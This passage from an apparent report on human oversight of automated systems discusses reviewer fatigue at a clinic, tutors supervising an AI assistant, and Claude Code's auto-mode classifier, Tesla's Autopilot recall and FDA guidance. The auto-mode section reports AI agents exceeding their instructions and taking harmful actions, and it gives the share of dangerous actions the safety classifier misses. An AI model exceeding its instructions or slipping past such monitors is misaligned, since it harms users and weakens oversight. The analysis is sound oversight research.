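5. Measure again to see whether the response worked.

There are four main responses. The organisation can *restore the planned practice* if the plan was sound and people are able to carry it out. It can *redesign the task* if competent people keep failing at it. It can *limit the system*, by reducing its permissions, its uses or the number of outputs, if no available reviewer could supervise it well enough. Or it can *change the plan to match practice* if the practice turns out to be safe. The choice depends largely on the cause:

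| Cause | Response that fits | Response that probably won't help |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | More reviewers or fewer outputs | Retraining |
| Habituation | Fewer prompts, kept for decisions that matter | More time per prompt |
| Faults have become rare | Seeded test cases in the normal work | A warning to stay alert |
| A tool that gets in the way | Repairing the tool | Discipline |
| Lost skill | Regular practice without the AI | A clearer screen |
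| Use for a new purpose | Blocking that use or writing a plan for it | Enforcing the old plan |

Changing the plan needs the strictest evidence because it is the easiest option and makes the gap disappear on paper. Suppose the clinic's nurses have their full two hours but skip the 40 drafts per shift that deal with paperwork, and a doctor's recheck finds that 0.5% of those are faulty. Approving them unread sends out 0.2 faulty replies per shift. The other 80 drafts contain about 5.8 faults, and nurses who catch 80% of them miss nearly 1.2, which brings the total to about 1.4, slightly over the limit of 1.2.

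But skipping the paperwork drafts also frees 40 minutes. If the nurses spend that time on the other drafts and their catch rate there rises to 83%, the total drops back within the limit. The clinic could adopt the shortcut as its official plan once it had confirmed the 83% by measurement and rechecked enough paperwork drafts to trust the 0.5%.

### The nurses with one hour

The original problem at the clinic was worse. The rota gave nurses one hour to review 120 drafts, and they approved half of them unread. This clearly raised risk, because 3.6 faulty replies went out per shift instead of 1.2. As a temporary safeguard, the clinic could switch off AI drafts about prescriptions the same day, since a wrong dose can kill. The rota seems to have been the cause, and the clinic could confirm this by checking whether nurses slow down when the queue is short.

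To restore the plan, the clinic has to add the missing hour of review. If it can't find the staff, it can limit the system to 60 drafts per shift, which a nurse can read properly in an hour. Somebody then has to write the other 60 replies from scratch, which would almost certainly take longer than the hour the clinic was trying to save.

When nurses read only half the drafts and catch 80% of the faults in those, 60% of all faults get through. To keep faulty replies to 1%, a redesign would have to cut the share of faulty drafts from 5% to about 1.7% before the nurses saw them. Even that may not be enough, because nurses tend to catch a smaller share of faults when faults are rare. Changing the plan to match what the nurses do would mean accepting three times as many faulty replies.

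The extra hour is therefore the best response, with the cap as a fallback. The software vendor could enforce the cap by releasing at most 60 drafts per nurse per hour. To test whether the response worked, the clinic can then plant 29 faulty drafts. Nurses who follow the plan would miss about 6 of them, compared with about 17 for nurses who still approve half the queue unread.

### Redesigning dull work

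Some reviewers have enough time but find the job tedious. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they supervised an AI learning assistant used by 159 statistics students. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and gave feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The students produced 2,493 interactions, so the tutors skipped most of them.

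In a workshop after six weeks, tutors described the work as repetitive and said they couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. It hadn't yet, because the lecturer wanted to assess the feedback before letting it affect students. In week nine, the researchers used the feedback collected so far to revise the assistant's instructions. They also added a filter for choosing conversations, a way to save conversations for later, an inbox with comments on the tutors' feedback, a page for sharing examples with other tutors, and a way to message students.

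Tutors liked the filter and the sharing page best. All but one reported a greater sense of mastery, though they still doubted that their work had much effect. Seven of the eight did not rate their connection to other people any higher, even though tutors had praised the sharing page. Some also used the new features in unintended ways. One used the student messages to correct the AI, and another saved conversations to discuss with colleagues.

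The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do, and a better screen can't resolve that disagreement. One tutor noticed that they had judged the same kind of behaviour in opposite ways in two chats. The researchers conclude that somebody in charge has to set the standard. In the clinic, the equivalent standard is the definition of a faulty draft. Without it, two careful nurses could reasonably make opposite decisions.

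This is useful evidence about what makes oversight tedious, but weak evidence about safety. Only eight people took part, they had about three weeks with the new features, and the researchers measured how the work felt rather than how many errors the tutors caught. Tutors used the filter to concentrate on conversations they found stimulating. If most errors were in the dull ones, the job could become more satisfying even as tutors caught a smaller share of the errors.

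### Automated approval in Claude Code

Anthropic redesigned its coding agent more radically, replacing most of the user's decisions with an automated check. According to Anthropic, this "auto mode" lets the agent read files, edit files within the project and take actions covered by the user's narrow allow-rules. A classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks actions, checks everything else. It first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reviews more carefully any action it would block. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

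When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, ordinary approval prompts return.

Anthropic tested the classifier on the same dangerous commands it had shown to 1,053 paid testers. The classifier blocked 89%, while the testers had stopped 13.6%. An earlier internal test was less favourable:

| Test | Dangerous actions | Share the classifier missed |
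|---|---|---|
| Commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions (earlier test) | 52 | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data (earlier test) | 1,000 | 5.7% |

The 17% figure is probably the most relevant to everyday use, because those 52 actions came from real sessions. But the sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic later strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% in tests with attacks devised by the safety company Apollo Research. The August post does not include a repeat of the test on the 52 real actions.

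Part of the 17% comes from a deliberate trade-off. The quick check alone missed only 6.6% of the real cases but would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the slower check cut those needless blocks to 0.4% but increased the misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user is better placed than the classifier to judge what they meant, so these cases are the most worth sending back to them.

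Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had explicitly asked for the harmful action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

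These percentages describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often, the two modes would have had the same overall rate of serious harm. Anthropic does not report how often it flagged sessions in each mode. Users also chose their own mode, and may have chosen differently for risky work.

One interpretation of the change is that Anthropic repaired a control that had failed. Many users had already turned the prompts off or written rules that let almost any command through. Auto mode ignores the broadest of those rules, so the commands they covered are checked again. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass checks altogether.

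The other interpretation is that Anthropic turned the drift into official policy, so that most users needn't read the commands they had already stopped reading. Anthropic itself called the change "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. It also compared auto mode only with its existing prompts, not with fewer or clearer ones. Better approval screens more than halved unsafe approvals in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, which suggests the old prompts were a weak baseline.

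For a typical user, the repair interpretation has more support. In the controlled experiment, keeping the old prompts as a second check would have stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. Even if the classifier misses 17% of dangerous commands, a person would have to catch more than 83% to do better. But Anthropic made this comparison itself. A fairer test would randomly assign users to auto mode, the old prompts or a smaller set of better prompts, and have outsiders count the harm across all their sessions.

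The case for ratification is stronger where mistakes do more harm. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, but auto mode shows no prompt when the classifier allows an action, so users have to remember to check. This advice is safety information, the weakest kind of control, and somebody needs to test whether users follow it. A company can improve on it by adding rules that block specific actions, or by turning auto mode off for engineers who work on live systems.

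More of the checking may also happen after the work is finished. Anthropic reports that auto-mode users on business plans ship about 25% more pull requests. If auto mode caused the increase, their colleagues have more to review, and the figure doesn't show whether they review it as carefully as before.

### The Autopilot recall

A company can install a remedy in almost every affected system without showing that it works. Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, investigated whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers engaged.

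NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. In 109 of these 211 crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 of those an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see it. Drivers crashed even though they met Tesla's criteria for being engaged, so meeting those criteria was poor evidence that a driver was paying attention.

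Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023. Its defect notice accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", though according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024), Tesla also made clear that it disagreed with the regulator's findings. The remedy was a software update with five parts:

- an option to switch Autopilot on with one pull of a lever instead of two, in which case steering by accident turns the whole system off and the driver is more likely to notice
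- stricter attention checks near traffic controls away from highways
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail the attention checks
- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen, in two models

Tesla's remedy mostly tried to get drivers to supervise Autopilot as intended through warnings and penalties. NHTSA had also found that Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to steer and switched off its own steering when they persisted, which could discourage them from taking part in the driving. The competing systems NHTSA tested let drivers steer and then resumed automatically. Tesla's remedy did not redesign Autopilot to do the same.

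In April 2024, NHTSA closed the original investigation and immediately opened another into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes after the update and preliminary test results among the reasons for the new investigation. NHTSA's letter to Tesla the following month, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), counts 20 such crashes, including all three types that had led to the recall. When testers obscured the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The one-pull option was off by default in cars that received the update, and drivers could change the setting while driving.

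The 20 crashes alone don't prove that the remedy failed, because the count has to be compared with how far people drove with the update installed. NHTSA asked Tesla for those distances, week by week. It also asked how Tesla had validated its design choices with human participants, and whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes those choices would prevent. It would have been better to settle these questions before release, because Tesla could not reliably answer them afterwards from its own data. Tesla mostly received crash data only when airbags or similar devices deployed, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to police.

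NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, nearly 99%, had the update on 28 January 2026. That figure measures installation, not whether the update improved drivers' supervision. The latest public document from the inquiry into the remedy appears to be a memo from NHTSA (2024) that gave Tesla until 28 August 2024 to finish answering the agency's questions. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion, more than two and a half years after opening the inquiry.

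### When a change needs new user testing

Medical device makers have a formal way to decide whether a change calls for new evidence about users. FDA's May 2026 guidance, which took effect that August, sets out four decision points. In the town hall on the guidance, FDA officials explained them roughly as follows:

- **A:** Is this a change to a device that FDA has already authorised? If so, go to B. If it is a new device, go to C, unless the maker can rely on evidence from one of its own products with a similar interface.
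- **B:** Does the change affect the interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling? If not, the submission is in Category 1. Otherwise, go to C.
- **C:** Does a new device have any critical tasks, or does a modification add or affect any? If not, the submission is in Category 2. Otherwise, go to D.
- **D:** Given the interface's history, its complexity and how well existing controls work, should FDA see new validation tests? If not, the submission is in Category 2. If so, it is in Category 3.

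| Category | What the maker submits | FDA's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A conclusion and a high-level summary | A better lesion-detection algorithm with the same interface |
| 2 | A detailed rationale for not submitting validation tests | An implanted pump with a larger reservoir, which physicians program as before |
| 3 | A full report with validation tests | The same pump with a colour touchscreen for programming |

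Decision Point D leaves the most room for judgement. *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that when a change affects critical tasks, a device maker may give a rationale instead of new tests, but should include objective evidence that the existing controls still work. One added example is a modified reusable duodenoscope, a type of device whose cleaning instructions many hospital staff had been unable to follow.

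If the clinic's reply software were a medical device, copying doses from the record into drafts would change the interface and affect a critical task. The company would reach Decision Point D and probably need new tests, since nurses might start trusting every dose they see. Adding an hour to the rota wouldn't go through this process, because it changes the clinic and not the product. Updating the AI model without changing the screen would normally fall into Category 1.

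FDA's lesion-detection example has the same weakness. Suppose the old software marks 85% of lesions and doctors find 60% of those it misses, for a combined rate of 94%. The new software marks 92%, but if doctors come to rely on it and find only 20% of those it misses, the combined rate drops to 93.6%. Patients are then slightly worse off, even though the screen looks identical. This would take a large shift in reliance, since patients would still benefit as long as doctors found more than 25% of the missed lesions. Finding out which had happened would require measuring how many lesions doctors find with the new software.

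FDA replied at the town hall that the categories govern only what a maker submits. FDA (2026) describes the guidance as a way to make its reviews more efficient, and makers still have to validate design changes under separate quality rules. A company that updates its algorithm could therefore test doctors' reliance thoroughly and submit only a summary.

The reply is correct about the rules, but it leaves a practical problem. A Category 1 submission should include a statement that the change does not affect the human factors considerations. It is uncertain whether this is true of a better detection algorithm, and the decision points don't cover the question. A company could make the statement in good faith because the screen is the same, without having looked at what doctors do.

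AI developers who borrow the procedure could fix this by adding a question to Decision Point B about whether the change affects how often the system is wrong, what kinds of mistakes it makes, or how often a person has to step in. If it does, the developer would repeat the catch-rate test even if the interface had not changed. For the reply software, the developer could test nurses on planted faults just before the update and again after several weeks with the new model.
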